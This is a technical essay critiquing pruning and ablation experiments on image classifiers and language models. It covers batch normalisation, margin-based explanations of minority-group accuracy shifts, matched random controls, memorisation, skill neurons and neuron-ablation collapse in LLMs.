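That constant can be far from the channel's usual output. Suppose γ is 1, β is 0, m is −2 and v is 1. With its trained weights, the channel has an average output of 0 and seldom goes above 2. After pruning, it outputs 2 at every position in every image, and the ReLU passes this on. Pruning has therefore fixed the channel at an unusually high value instead of removing it. If m were +2, the output would be −2, which the ReLU would turn into zero.

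Small random weights keep x close to zero, so the output is nearly the same constant that pruning gives, with slight variation. If that unusual constant causes the damage, random replacement will cause the same damage as pruning. Replacing the channel's output with its usual average would avoid this problem.

Ioffe and Szegedy point out that when the network recomputes the averages for each batch, multiplying all the filter's weights by a constant leaves the normalised output unchanged, because the mean and spread grow in proportion. A filter with tiny random weights therefore produces a random pattern at full strength, while a filter of exact zeros produces β everywhere. These two outputs become similar only when σ is so small that c dominates the denominator, which happens far below σ = 0.005. At σ = 0.005, a filter with 576 independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, has an output variance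 of 576 × 0.000025 = 0.0144, whereas c is 0.00001 by default in PyTorch, the software that You and colleagues used.

An experimenter who left a network in training mode would therefore get almost the same results at noise scales of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and those results could differ greatly from pruning. The close match on CelebA suggests that You and colleagues used stored averages, as researchers normally do when testing a network.

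This property also makes the norm ranking harder to interpret. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) describes each filter followed by batch normalisation as scale-invariant. During training, doubling such a filter's weights doesn't change the network's output, so a large norm is weak evidence that the network relies on the filter.

### When agreement counts as evidence

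An observation supports a claim to the extent that it was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the chosen units are distinctive, the rule is:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if distinctive) / P(match if not distinctive).

All these probabilities take the pruning result as known. Suppose someone who has seen it thinks there is a 50% chance that the units are distinctive. If small random replacement would match pruning 99% of the time whether or not they are, the ratio is 1 and a match would leave the chance at 50%. Even if ordinary units matched only 95% of the time, a match would raise the chance only to 51%.

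Altering comparison units could move the odds much further than altering the same units in another way. As an invented example, suppose an experimenter prunes the chosen channels and 99 similar sets, and the chosen set causes one of the five largest shifts. An ordinary set would do this 5% of the time. If a distinctive set would do it 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 16, which raises a 50% chance that the chosen set is distinctive to 94%.

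Philosophers of science call a result robust if it appears under several different methods, but they disagree about how the methods must differ for this agreement to support the result. One common view is that the methods should be probabilistically independent, for example in their chances of misleading the experimenter. Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new method should instead be able to rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open.

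Schupbach's main example is the jittery motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in water in 1827. Brown tried other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a life force. The experiments were mostly alike, but each could have come out differently if a rival explanation had been true. Schupbach also describes a result that failed such a test. Early electron microscope pictures of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome. Biologists concluded that it was an artefact because it did not appear when they prepared the samples in other ways.

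In Schupbach's formal version, the new result must be nearly certain if the favoured explanation is true and nearly impossible if the rival is. When the rival is that the chosen channels are ordinary, random replacement at a very small σ meets only the first condition, because replacing ordinary channels would also match pruning them. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for theoretical models, where scientists compare predictions from models built on different assumptions. Pruning experiments are closer to Brown's case, since researchers intervene directly on the thing they want to understand.

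A defender of the second experiment could reply that it excludes some errors. Exact zeros might have a peculiar effect, as they do when the network recomputes its batch averages. A bug might also make the pruning code wipe out more than the intended channels. If the experimenter wrote separate code for random replacement, matching results would make such a bug less likely.

This is a fair defence of the experiment as a check on the claim that the channels are sensitive. On Schupbach's account, the value of excluding a rival explanation depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explained the earlier results. With stored averages, there was little reason to suspect that a weight of exactly zero would behave very differently from a weight of 0.005, so excluding that possibility adds little. A programming mistake may be a more serious worry. But excluding either one does not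 show whether other channels would have caused the same shift.

You and colleagues also made a comparison whose outcome was not settled in advance. In the journal version, they added measurements on test pictures. Zeroing the three channels with the largest norms shifted accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.72 points in training and only 0.31 in testing. This gap is some evidence of memorisation, although it rests on six training birds. The other minority group, landbirds on water, does not fit the pattern, since zeroing the same channels shifted its accuracy by 1.63 points in training and 2.17 in testing.

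### Random changes that could have disagreed with pruning

A random change is more informative when it gives the unit a signal about as strong as the one it lost. The simplest way to do this is to draw random weights and rescale them to the norm of the trained weights, |w|. In the approximation above, this adds ½|w|² tr(H)/d to the damage from pruning. The result then depends heavily on how the network uses the unit.

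Take a unit with 100 weights, a norm of 1 and no gradient. If the curvature is 10 along the line from w to zero and 0.1 in every other direction, replacement with random weights of the same norm does only 2% more damage than pruning. Nearly all the damage comes from losing the trained signal, and the random signal adds little. If the curvatures are swapped, the formula predicts that replacement does 100 times as much damage as pruning. The exact figure means little for such a large change, but a random signal would clearly harm the network much more than a missing one. Replacement with small random weights would do only 25% more damage than pruning in the second case, and almost no more in the first.

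The experimenter can also shuffle the trained weights into a random order, which preserves their norm and their sum. For the neuron with weights 0.6 and −0.8 and inputs 2 and 1, swapping the weights changes the weighted sum of the inputs from 0.4 to −1.0. Preserving the sum of the weights can matter a great deal when the inputs come from a ReLU, because none of them is negative. If the inputs have similar averages, the shuffled filter's average output stays close to the mean stored by batch normalisation, which is then less likely to turn the output into an unusual constant. A large fall in accuracy would then suggest that the network depends on the arrangement of the weights and not just on the channel's general level of activity.

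An experimenter could also increase σ in steps until the random weights are as large as the trained ones. Ideally, σ would be set separately for each channel, perhaps at 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the typical size of its trained weights. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, similarly added Gaussian noise with the same variance as the weights they were altering. At the low end, random replacement has to match pruning if the network uses stored averages. The test becomes informative at the high end, where the two methods can give different results.

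These stronger changes still need comparison units. In the equal-curvature example, random weights at the trained scale do twice as much damage as zeros whether h is large or small, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether a unit is important. An experimenter could apply the same replacement to many sets of three channels from the same layers, with similar norms, and see where the chosen three fall in the range of accuracy shifts.

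## Unusual channels or easily disturbed images

When the same damage to a network shifts accuracy more for a minority group of images than for the rest, the cause could lie in the channels or in the images. The channels may do something special for the minority group, as You and colleagues propose. Or the network may classify minority images by such narrow margins that damage to almost any working channel would change some of its answers. Replacing the channels with random weights instead of zeros doesn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a larger minority shift under either method.

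### How far an image is from the boundary

A two-class network gives an image a score for each class and picks the class with the higher score. The image's margin is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score, so it is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. An image with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary, so the margin measures how far an image is from getting a different answer.

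Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and average 3 in the majority group and 0 in the minority group. An experimenter then zeroes a channel, which lowers every image's margin by 0.3.

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin before | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy before | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Average margin after | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Accuracy after | 96.4% | 42.1% |
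| Fall in accuracy, in points | 1.3 | 7.9 |

The minority group loses six times as much accuracy, although the channel contributed the same amount to every image's margin and the network has no unit specific to either group. Only images with margins between 0 and 0.3 change from right to wrong, and a much larger share of the minority group falls in that range. For a small shift, the fall in accuracy is roughly the shift times the density of images at the boundary. That density is 0.27 per unit of margin in the minority group and 0.036 in the majority group.

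The loss behaves similarly. For an image with margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). From the boundary (m = 0) to a margin of 3, the size of its slope falls from 0.5 to 0.047 and its curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.045. A group near the boundary therefore tends to have a larger gradient and a larger Hessian across the whole network, and these two quantities predict pruning damage.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports that when VGG-19, a convolutional network, was trained on photographs of faces and then pruned, demographic groups with larger gradients and Hessians before pruning lost more accuracy. Groups closer to the decision boundary had larger Hessians. Heavier pruning made the groups' accuracies more unequal.

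Margins also affect which channels a gradient ranking selects. An image that the network classifies confidently and correctly adds almost nothing to its group's gradient, so images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it dominate the ranking. According to their methods section, You and colleagues computed gradients from 128 images sampled from the 256 that the network predicted worst. This procedure cannot be applied separately to each minority group, since neither contains 256 training images. But any ranking computed this way would favour the channels that most affect badly classified images.

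### Predicting the shifts from accuracy alone

The margin explanation can be checked against the published figures. If the margins in every group follow bell curves of equal width, a group's accuracy before pruning determines its average margin relative to that width. The shift in one group then predicts the shift in another. The table below uses landbirds on land to predict landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water to predict waterbirds on land. It assumes that all the shifts were decreases. The pruned channels are those with the largest norms.

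| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, predicted | Landbirds on water, reported | Waterbirds on land, predicted | Waterbirds on land, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 |

This crude model works well for landbirds on water and even predicts the jump between three and five channels. Five channels did more damage than three to landbirds in general, and landbirds on water were easier to disturb.

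The model fails for waterbirds on land when two or three channels are missing. It predicts a change of at most one bird, but the reported changes are four and six birds. Missing channels that were specifically important for those pictures would explain the larger changes, but the evidence comes from only about five birds.

The CelebA results also follow the order that margins would suggest. The slides by You and colleagues give accuracies of 99.86% for non-blond men, 97.78% for non-blond women, 85.88% for blond women and 36.99% for blond men. The lower a group's accuracy, the more it shifted when the three top-ranked channels were pruned. Blond women are not a minority group here, yet their accuracy shifted by 5.29 points, about twenty times the shift for non-blond men. If the pruned network had the accuracies on the slides, the shift among blond women would predict a shift of 7.7 points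 among blond men even if no channels were devoted to them, which is not far below the reported 9.66.

The test images give the best evidence that margin alone does not explain the results. Before pruning, the Waterbirds network correctly classified 56.98% of waterbirds on land in the test set, compared with 69.64% in training. The test group was therefore closer to the boundary and should have been at least as easy to disturb. But when the three channels with the largest norms were pruned, this group shifted by 0.31 points in the test set, less than the 1.77 points for landbirds on land. For landbirds on water, a margin-only model predicts a test shift of about 7.6 points, but You and colleagues report 2.17.

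Someone who favours the margin explanation could reply that training changes the shape of the curve. Training adjusts the network strongly for an image it gets wrong and much less once it gets the image right, so many minority training images may sit just on the correct side of the boundary. The training images would then be more fragile than a bell curve implies, while test images would not be affected in this way because the network was not adjusted to fit them.

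If this reply is right, the network still treats its training images differently from new ones, which is close to what memorisation means, but the memory isn't confined to a few channels. A network could use thousands of channels to move an unusual image just across the decision boundary, and damage to many different sets of channels would then move it back. Measuring every image's margin before and after pruning would show whether the training images do lie close to the boundary.

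The idea that networks memorise exceptions has support apart from pruning experiments. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) describe networks that learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorise the examples that deviate from it. They argue that spurious features are particularly harmful when combined with memorisation. This account concerns what a network learns and can be true wherever the network stores the exceptions.

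However, networks do more than memorise minority pictures. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds with and without the minority groups. Ordinary training on the full set gave 74.9% accuracy on the worst test group, and leaving out the 240 minority pictures reduced this to 33.4%, so the networks must have learned something from those pictures that applied to new birds. Some of the channels that matter to minority training images may therefore help to recognise birds against an unfamiliar background.

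### A control that changed nothing

You and colleagues' slides include a control in which they zeroed "non-critical" neurons instead of the top-ranked ones. They did this nine times, zeroing between 0.01% and 3% of the neurons. If these were channels of ResNet-50, 3% was about 800. All nine rows of the control table contain the same four numbers.

| Group | Change listed in every row | Exact accuracy before pruning | Accuracy to two decimals |
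|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.001338% | 3,405 / 3,498 = 97.341338% | 97.34% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.003913% | 88 / 184 = 47.826087% | 47.83% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.002857% | 39 / 56 = 69.642857% | 69.64% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.004816% | 1,032 / 1,057 = 97.634816% | 97.63% |

In each group, the listed change is exactly the difference between the last two columns. Someone evidently subtracted the accuracy after pruning from a baseline given to only two decimal places. A real change would be much larger, since a single bird changes the accuracy by at least 0.029 percentage points even in the largest group. The number of correct answers therefore stayed the same in all four groups, no matter how many neurons the researchers zeroed.

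These changes had no net impact on the accuracy of any group, though You and colleagues conclude that they had "minimal impact on the accuracy of all groups". Newly right answers could have cancelled newly wrong ones within a group, but it is hard to believe that this happened in all 36 entries.

The slides do not explain how the researchers chose the non-critical neurons. They may have chosen neurons with the smallest weights or gradients, or ones that had already proved harmless. A coding error could also produce this table, if the program reported the original network's accuracy each time.

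Even if the code worked, inert units make a weak comparison, because setting a weight to zero when it is already close to zero barely changes the network. The comparison shows that removing a working channel does more than removing an idle one, which would be true whether or not the working channel was unusual. It also cannot test the margin explanation, because a change that moves no margins will not disturb even the most fragile image.

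The table provides a modest check on the procedure. If the code worked, running the pruning program did not by itself lower minority accuracy, and the network could do without at least some neurons. But to show that the chosen channels are distinctive, an experiment has to compare them with other channels that also affect the network's output.

### Matching by layer and norm

A random draw from the whole network would be better than a set of inert units, but it would still favour some layers. About 81% of the convolutional channels in ResNet-50 are in the last two of its four main stages. If the chosen channels are in earlier stages, most of the randomly drawn ones would be in later stages, and any difference between the two groups could be due to the stage.

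The norm matters because zeroing a channel with large weights is a bigger change than zeroing one with small weights. Matching both layer and norm removes these two differences. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. For each chosen channel, list the other channels in its layer whose norms are within, say, 20% of its own.
2. Draw one channel at random from each list, to make a comparison set of the same size as the chosen set.
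3. Zero the comparison set and record the change in every group, with its sign.
4. Restore the network and repeat with new draws, perhaps 999 times.
5. Count how many comparison sets lower minority accuracy at least as much as the chosen set does.

If 29 of the 999 comparison sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the chosen set is in the top 3% of all 1,000. If 400 do, the chosen channels are sensitive, but not unusually so.

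The margin explanation and the special-channel explanation predict different results. If minority images are simply fragile, comparison sets that damage the majority groups about as much as the chosen channels do should also damage the minority groups about as much. If the chosen channels serve the minority groups in particular, they should shift minority accuracy more than comparison sets that shift majority accuracy by the same amount. Telling the two explanations apart requires both groups' results from every draw.

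The channel with the largest norm in a network can only be matched with channels that have somewhat smaller norms. Some layers may have no other channel within 20% of the target's norm, and widening the range weakens the match. Batch normalisation also makes norm an imperfect guide to a channel's influence, so an experimenter could match channels on the typical variation of their output as well as on norm.

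The experimenter could also match each minority image with majority images that have the same label and nearly the same margin, then test them all under the same damage to the network. If the network's answers still change more often on the minority images, their small margins cannot be the reason. This would be difficult for waterbirds on land because there are so few training pictures of them, but CelebA has many more pictures of blond men.

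### Counting the channels needed to flip an image

Maini and colleagues developed a method for counting the channels that support a network's answer for a single image. They applied it to ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, using 1,000 correctly labelled training images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 deliberately mislabelled ones. For each image, their program zeroed one channel after another until the network changed its answer.

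The program chose each channel from the gradient of

loss on this image − average loss on a random batch of training images.

A large value meant that removing the channel seemed likely to harm this image but not the others. The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five draws. This made it harder for the search to succeed by exploiting the tiny weaknesses that networks have around almost any input.

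Mislabelled images flipped after an average of 5.1 removals, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, and more than 90% of the mislabelled images flipped after fewer than ten. Maini and colleagues also found that flipping a mislabelled image left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10% higher on average than flipping a correctly labelled one. They concluded that a few neurons, scattered over several layers, are responsible for memorised examples.

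Small margins could produce the same counts. Suppose each removal lowers an image's margin by 0.3. An image with a margin of 1.4 will flip after five removals and one with a margin of 4.7 after sixteen, even if both depend on the same kinds of channels. Mislabelled images plausibly have smaller margins, since the network must give an answer that conflicts with what the picture shows. Maini and colleagues did not match the two sets of images by margin.

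The lighter damage to other images is not independent evidence either, because removing 16 channels would ordinarily harm a network more than removing five. The comparison would be fairer if the same number of channels were removed for both kinds of image, or if the damage were divided by the number removed.

The researchers suggest using the count to find wrong labels in a data set. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, the mislabelled one had the lower count about 89% of the time, so the count is a useful detector whatever the reason for the difference. Two other detectors don't involve locating any channels. One, based on how soon the network learned each image, scored 87%, and the other, based on how soon it forgot the image, scored 93%.

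Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, applied the same search to a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using photographs of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. The photographs of blond men needed considerably fewer channel removals, and removing the channels found for them did less harm to the worst group's training accuracy. They took this as a sign of memorisation, but they did not match the photographs by margin, so the same objections apply.

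Their next experiment is harder to explain by margins alone. For each photograph of a blond man, they removed the channels it depended on and measured accuracy on blond men in the test set, the worst group. Accuracy rose in about 75% of cases. Flipping a correctly classified blond man means changing the answer from "blond" to "not blond", so if the removal pushed every photograph in that direction, accuracy should have fallen. The rise fits the idea that some of the channels held details of training photographs that misled the network about new ones.

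Nanfack and Belilovsky did not repeat the test with channels that flip majority photographs, or with random channels. If removing those channels also helped the worst group, the benefit would be little evidence of memorisation, because a network that answers "blond" too rarely for men might improve after many kinds of damage.

They then trained a network with a version of Maini and colleagues' method, which ties neurons to particular examples. At one point in the network, all the photographs shared 20% of the channels, and each also used a random 20% of the rest. Accuracy on the worst group levelled off at around 45% with these extra channels switched on, but reached about 80% with them switched off.

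The gain was smaller against a separately trained ordinary network. In a benchmark of many methods, ordinary training scored 69.1% on the worst CelebA group and FairDropout scored 75.6%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 57.6% and 77.8%. These results show that training can direct harmful information into known channels, but not that ordinary training by itself concentrates it in a few channels.

The flipping method could separate the two explanations with one more measurement. For each image, an experimenter could count how many channels must be removed to flip the network's answer, first when the program chooses the channels and then when it removes random channels matched by layer and norm. Both counts should be low if the image has a small margin, but only the first should be low if the answer depends on a few particular channels.

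In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation without flipping answers. They give every training image an extra, random label and train a small additional classifier to predict it from the signals inside the network. Since the random label is unrelated to what the picture shows, the classifier can succeed only if those signals identify individual images. This is a more direct measure of memorisation than a fall in accuracy. It can compare layers but does not pick out single channels.

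### Do large weights and gradients identify important units?

The choice of channels by You and colleagues assumes that a large norm or gradient is a useful sign of importance. Two studies from 2026 tested rankings of this kind, but neither measured minority groups, so their results are evidence only about whether the rankings find sensitive or distinctive units in general.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared large weights with random ones. Their "neuron" is a single weight, much smaller than a channel. They sorted a network's weights by absolute size, divided them into ten equal intervals, and altered one interval at a time by adding or subtracting a constant, or by multiplying or dividing. For comparison, they made the same change to a random tenth of the weights. The table gives the falls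 in accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the random results averaged over ten draws.

| Change | ResNet-18, largest tenth | ResNet-18, random tenth | ResNet-50, largest tenth | ResNet-50, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 45.18 | 6.33 | 33.75 | 7.55 |
| Subtracting | 38.39 | 7.41 | 39.45 | 4.88 |
| Multiplying | 74.38 | 5.08 | 66.63 | 3.35 |
| Dividing | 79.33 | 3.33 | 71.94 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues give these figures in percentage points, but they list falls of more than 60 points on a second image collection, which is impossible because the networks' accuracy there was about 40% at most. The figures may be percentages of the original accuracy, in which case the comparison between large and random weights would still hold.

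Multiplying and dividing change large weights by larger amounts, so the results in those two rows are partly due to the experiment's design, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding and subtracting change every weight by the same amount, and changing the largest tenth still did four to eight times as much damage. This is evidence that networks are more sensitive to changes in their large weights.

The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence that size itself is the reason, because the random weights were drawn from the whole network without matching by layer. Layers whose filters have few inputs usually start training with larger weights, so sorting all the weights together by size partly sorts them by layer. Drawing as many random weights from each layer as the selection by size took would remove this difference.

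Chen and colleagues also ranked weights by how much accuracy fell when they zeroed each one alone. At most, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth of this ranking were also in the top tenth by size, compared with about 10% by chance. The true overlap may be higher, because zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking is very noisy.

Finally, the researchers zeroed weights permanently and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. Without the largest tenth of the weights, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, only removing a band around the largest 0.1% caused lasting damage, and the networks nearly recovered from the loss of the others. A small set of very large weights may therefore matter to the whole network. If so, zeroing them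 should shift fragile minority images most, even if the weights have no special connection with those images.

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, tested gradients in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The transformers learned either to reverse a sequence of numbers or to sort it. Each transformer had 20 components, all far larger than a single channel. For each component, Ye measured the size of the gradient, then replaced the component's output with its average and recorded the fall in accuracy. Both measurements used sequences longer than those in training.

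Ye compared the two rankings with a correlation that is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Over ten networks per task, the correlation averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting. The sorting results ranged from −0.11 to 0.73. In the network with the lowest correlation, components with larger gradients tended to matter slightly less.

In that last network, replacing two components with small gradients cut accuracy from 65% to 33%, and replacing two with large gradients raised it to 68.5%. This contrast is partly a result of selection, because Ye chose the components by comparing their gradients with the damage that replacing them had already caused. The correlations avoid this problem because they include all 20 components.

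Ye also measured accuracy on sequences of ordinary length in nine of the sorting networks, after removing components whose gradients had overstated their importance. In eight of the networks, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of nine points to a loss of six. In the ninth, accuracy fell from 91% to 52%.

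## Language models: the same change to chosen and random neurons

Researchers who study language models have often made the same change to the chosen neurons and to an equal number of random ones, a comparison missing from the Waterbirds experiments. How much this comparison shows depends on where the random neurons come from and how many times the researchers draw them.

Many of these neurons belong to the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the feed-forward part computes one activation per neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's list of output weights, and adds up the results:

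layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + a constant.

Here a₁ is the first neuron's activation, which is a single number, and v₁ is its list of output weights.

### Neurons that predict the right answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activation alone predicts the right answer. They used RoBERTa, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They adapted the model by prompt tuning, which meant keeping its weights fixed and training only 127 artificial tokens placed in front of each text.

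For a task with two answers, they scored each neuron as follows:

1. Average the neuron's activation at one artificial token over all the training texts. This average is the baseline.
2. For each validation text, count the neuron as predicting "positive" if its activation is above the baseline and "negative" if it is not. Call the share of correct predictions A.
3. Take A or 1 − A, whichever is larger. A neuron that is right only 8% of the time therefore scores 92%, because reversing its predictions would make them right 92% of the time.
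4. Keep the neuron's best score over the 127 tokens. Repeat with five separately trained sets of tokens and average the five results.

On one collection of film reviews, the best single neuron scored 91.6%, and the whole model with its trained prompt scored 91.8%. Picking the best of thousands of neurons will inflate the top score somewhat, but the effect was small, since the best neuron in a RoBERTa with random weights reached only 52.8% on the same reviews.

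A neuron's activation can predict the answer without helping the network produce it, so Wang and colleagues also altered the neurons. They added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) to the activations in order of the neurons' scores, from highest to lowest, and recorded accuracy as they disturbed more neurons. They then repeated the test in random order. On every task, accuracy fell much further when they disturbed the high-scoring neurons, which they call skill neurons. They ran five trials and plotted the gap but did not state its size.

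They also compared the effects of disturbing skill neurons chosen for different tasks. When the model judged the sentiment of tweets, disturbing neurons chosen for film reviews did more damage than disturbing neurons chosen for unrelated tasks, such as sorting news by topic. This is a harder test than a comparison with random neurons, because both sets of neurons carry information useful for some task.

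The result also depended on how Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons. In one comparison they used the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. The top neurons in that ranking mattered no more than random ones, so the test could have shown the same for the skill neurons.

The researchers also kept only the top 2% of skill neurons working in nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers and fixed the other 98% at their baselines. With a prompt tuned for the reduced model, accuracy on the film reviews was 89.3%. They did not try keeping a random 2%, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy depended on choosing skill neurons.

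### Noise and pruning agree about the gap

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa and in T5, another language model. They pruned neurons instead of adding noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same amount of noise would have disturbed the two models to different degrees.

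They zeroed between 1% and 15% of the neurons, choosing either the best predictors, called skill neurons, or an equal number at random. In both T5 and RoBERTa, zeroing the skill neurons reduced accuracy more. Zeroing random neurons hardly affected T5 but sometimes reduced RoBERTa's accuracy sharply. Like Wang and colleagues, they present these results as plots.

Two experiments on RoBERTa altered skill neurons in different ways, and each compared them with random neurons. Three tasks appear in both studies. The agreement between these studies is stronger evidence than the agreement between pruning and small random replacement on Waterbirds, because pruning differs more from added noise than from small random replacement. Pruning a neuron changes the layer's output by −av, so a more active neuron causes a larger change. Added noise changes the output by εv, which doesn't depend on the neuron's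 activity. With σ = 0.1, noise typically changes the output five times as much as pruning does for a neuron with an activation of 0.02, but only a twentieth as much for a neuron with an activation of 2.

Wang and colleagues found that adding noise of a fixed size to skill neurons did clearly more damage than adding it to random neurons. This rules out an explanation that the pruning result leaves open, that pruning skill neurons does more damage only because they are more active than average. If that were the only reason, noise of the same size should have done equal damage in both groups.

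Both studies found a consistent difference between the effects of changing skill neurons and making the same change to random neurons. If skill neurons were ordinary, neither study should have found this difference, whatever the method.

Two other explanations are consistent with both experiments. Skill neurons might have larger output weights, which would increase the effects of both pruning and noise. They might also be concentrated in layers where any damage greatly reduces performance. Ackermann and Ohmer report that the most predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers. They say they ran their analyses for each layer at once, which suggests that they took the same share of neurons from every layer, but they do not explain how they chose the random ones.

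The T5 comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the model's neurons are inactive at any given moment. Ackermann and Ohmer point out that many of the randomly chosen neurons would have had an activation of zero anyway, so pruning them changes nothing. Part of the gap in T5 is therefore due to comparing active neurons with inactive ones, much as in the control on You and colleagues' slides. A fairer comparison would use random neurons with typical activations similar to those of the chosen neurons.

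Ackermann and Ohmer also tested the models on adversarial texts, which are altered to mislead language models. Pruning the skill neurons they had found with ordinary texts reduced T5's accuracy on adversarial texts more than random pruning did, but in RoBERTa it did no more damage than random pruning. They suggest that RoBERTa does not use the same skill neurons on adversarial texts. However, RoBERTa's accuracy on the adversarial tasks was only 37% and 45% before pruning, below the 50% expected from guessing. Pruning that made its answers more random could have raised its accuracy, so a fall in accuracy is a poor test of a neuron's importance here.

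### A few neurons and a collapse

Skill neurons make up a sizeable share of a network. More recent studies report that pruning a handful of neurons can destroy a language model's ability to write.

Qin and colleagues searched 21 models for critical neurons by zeroing those most sensitive to noisy input until perplexity had risen tenfold. They averaged each neuron's response over 100 noisy versions of a single 30-token passage, and measured the damage on other texts after the search. The search stopped after zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons.

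Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that take a picture and a question and reply in words. They first published the study in December 2025. They scored each neuron by

average of |gradient|^α × |activation|

over photographs of ten kinds of object, then zeroed neurons from the top down. For the model LLaVA they set α to 0, so the ranking used only the size of the activation. For InstructBLIP they set α to 1, which brings in the gradient as well. They stopped when perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the model's descriptions no longer matched the pictures.

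The table gives examples from both studies. The picture models' results are for photographs of dogs. The gate and down-projections are two of the weight matrices in the feed-forward part of a layer.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
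| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| LLaVA, gate projection | 5 | 2.20 | 8,820 |
| LLaVA, down-projection | 4 | 2.20 | 14,400 |
| InstructBLIP, gate projection | 3,100 | 1.75 | 138 |
| InstructBLIP, down-projection | 2,400 | 1.75 | 3,780 |

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about that number. The pruned Llama models had far higher perplexities, which means they were making confident wrong predictions as well as losing information. Zero may itself be a harmful value for neurons that normally have very large activations.

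Some models collapsed less than others. Qin and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity about fourteenfold by pruning 45 neurons. When they aimed for a hundredfold rise, their search went past 1,000 neurons without reaching it.

The proportions that Qin and colleagues report also can't be compared with those of Ji and colleagues, because the two studies count neurons differently. Qin and colleagues describe three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion in a model with 72 billion parameters. Their figures for Llama-3-8B imply about 226 million neurons, while Ji and colleagues count about 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture. Five neurons are a tiny fraction by either count.

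Most of the neurons that Qin and colleagues found are in the down-projection, which multiplies activations by output weights and adds up the results. Lu and colleagues define a neuron in this matrix as one of the 4,096 numbers in the layer's output. Zeroing one of these numbers removes part of the contribution of every feed-forward neuron in the layer. This is a much broader change than zeroing one of RoBERTa's skill neurons, even though each counts as one neuron.

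Lu and colleagues used a different ranking for each model, so the difference between LLaVA and InstructBLIP is hard to interpret. They describe InstructBLIP as more robust because the search needed at least 1,000 neurons, but the InstructBLIP ranking may have been worse at finding a small critical set. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest set.

### Why neurons can look harmless one at a time

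For two of the Llama models, Qin and colleagues pruned every combination of the four chosen neurons. The table gives the range of perplexities for each number of neurons pruned.

| Neurons pruned | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 13.44 to 13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 13.86 to 14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 15.39 to 30.22 |
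| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Someone who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that no single neuron was critical. In Llama-3.2-3B, pruning one of the four even improved perplexity very slightly.

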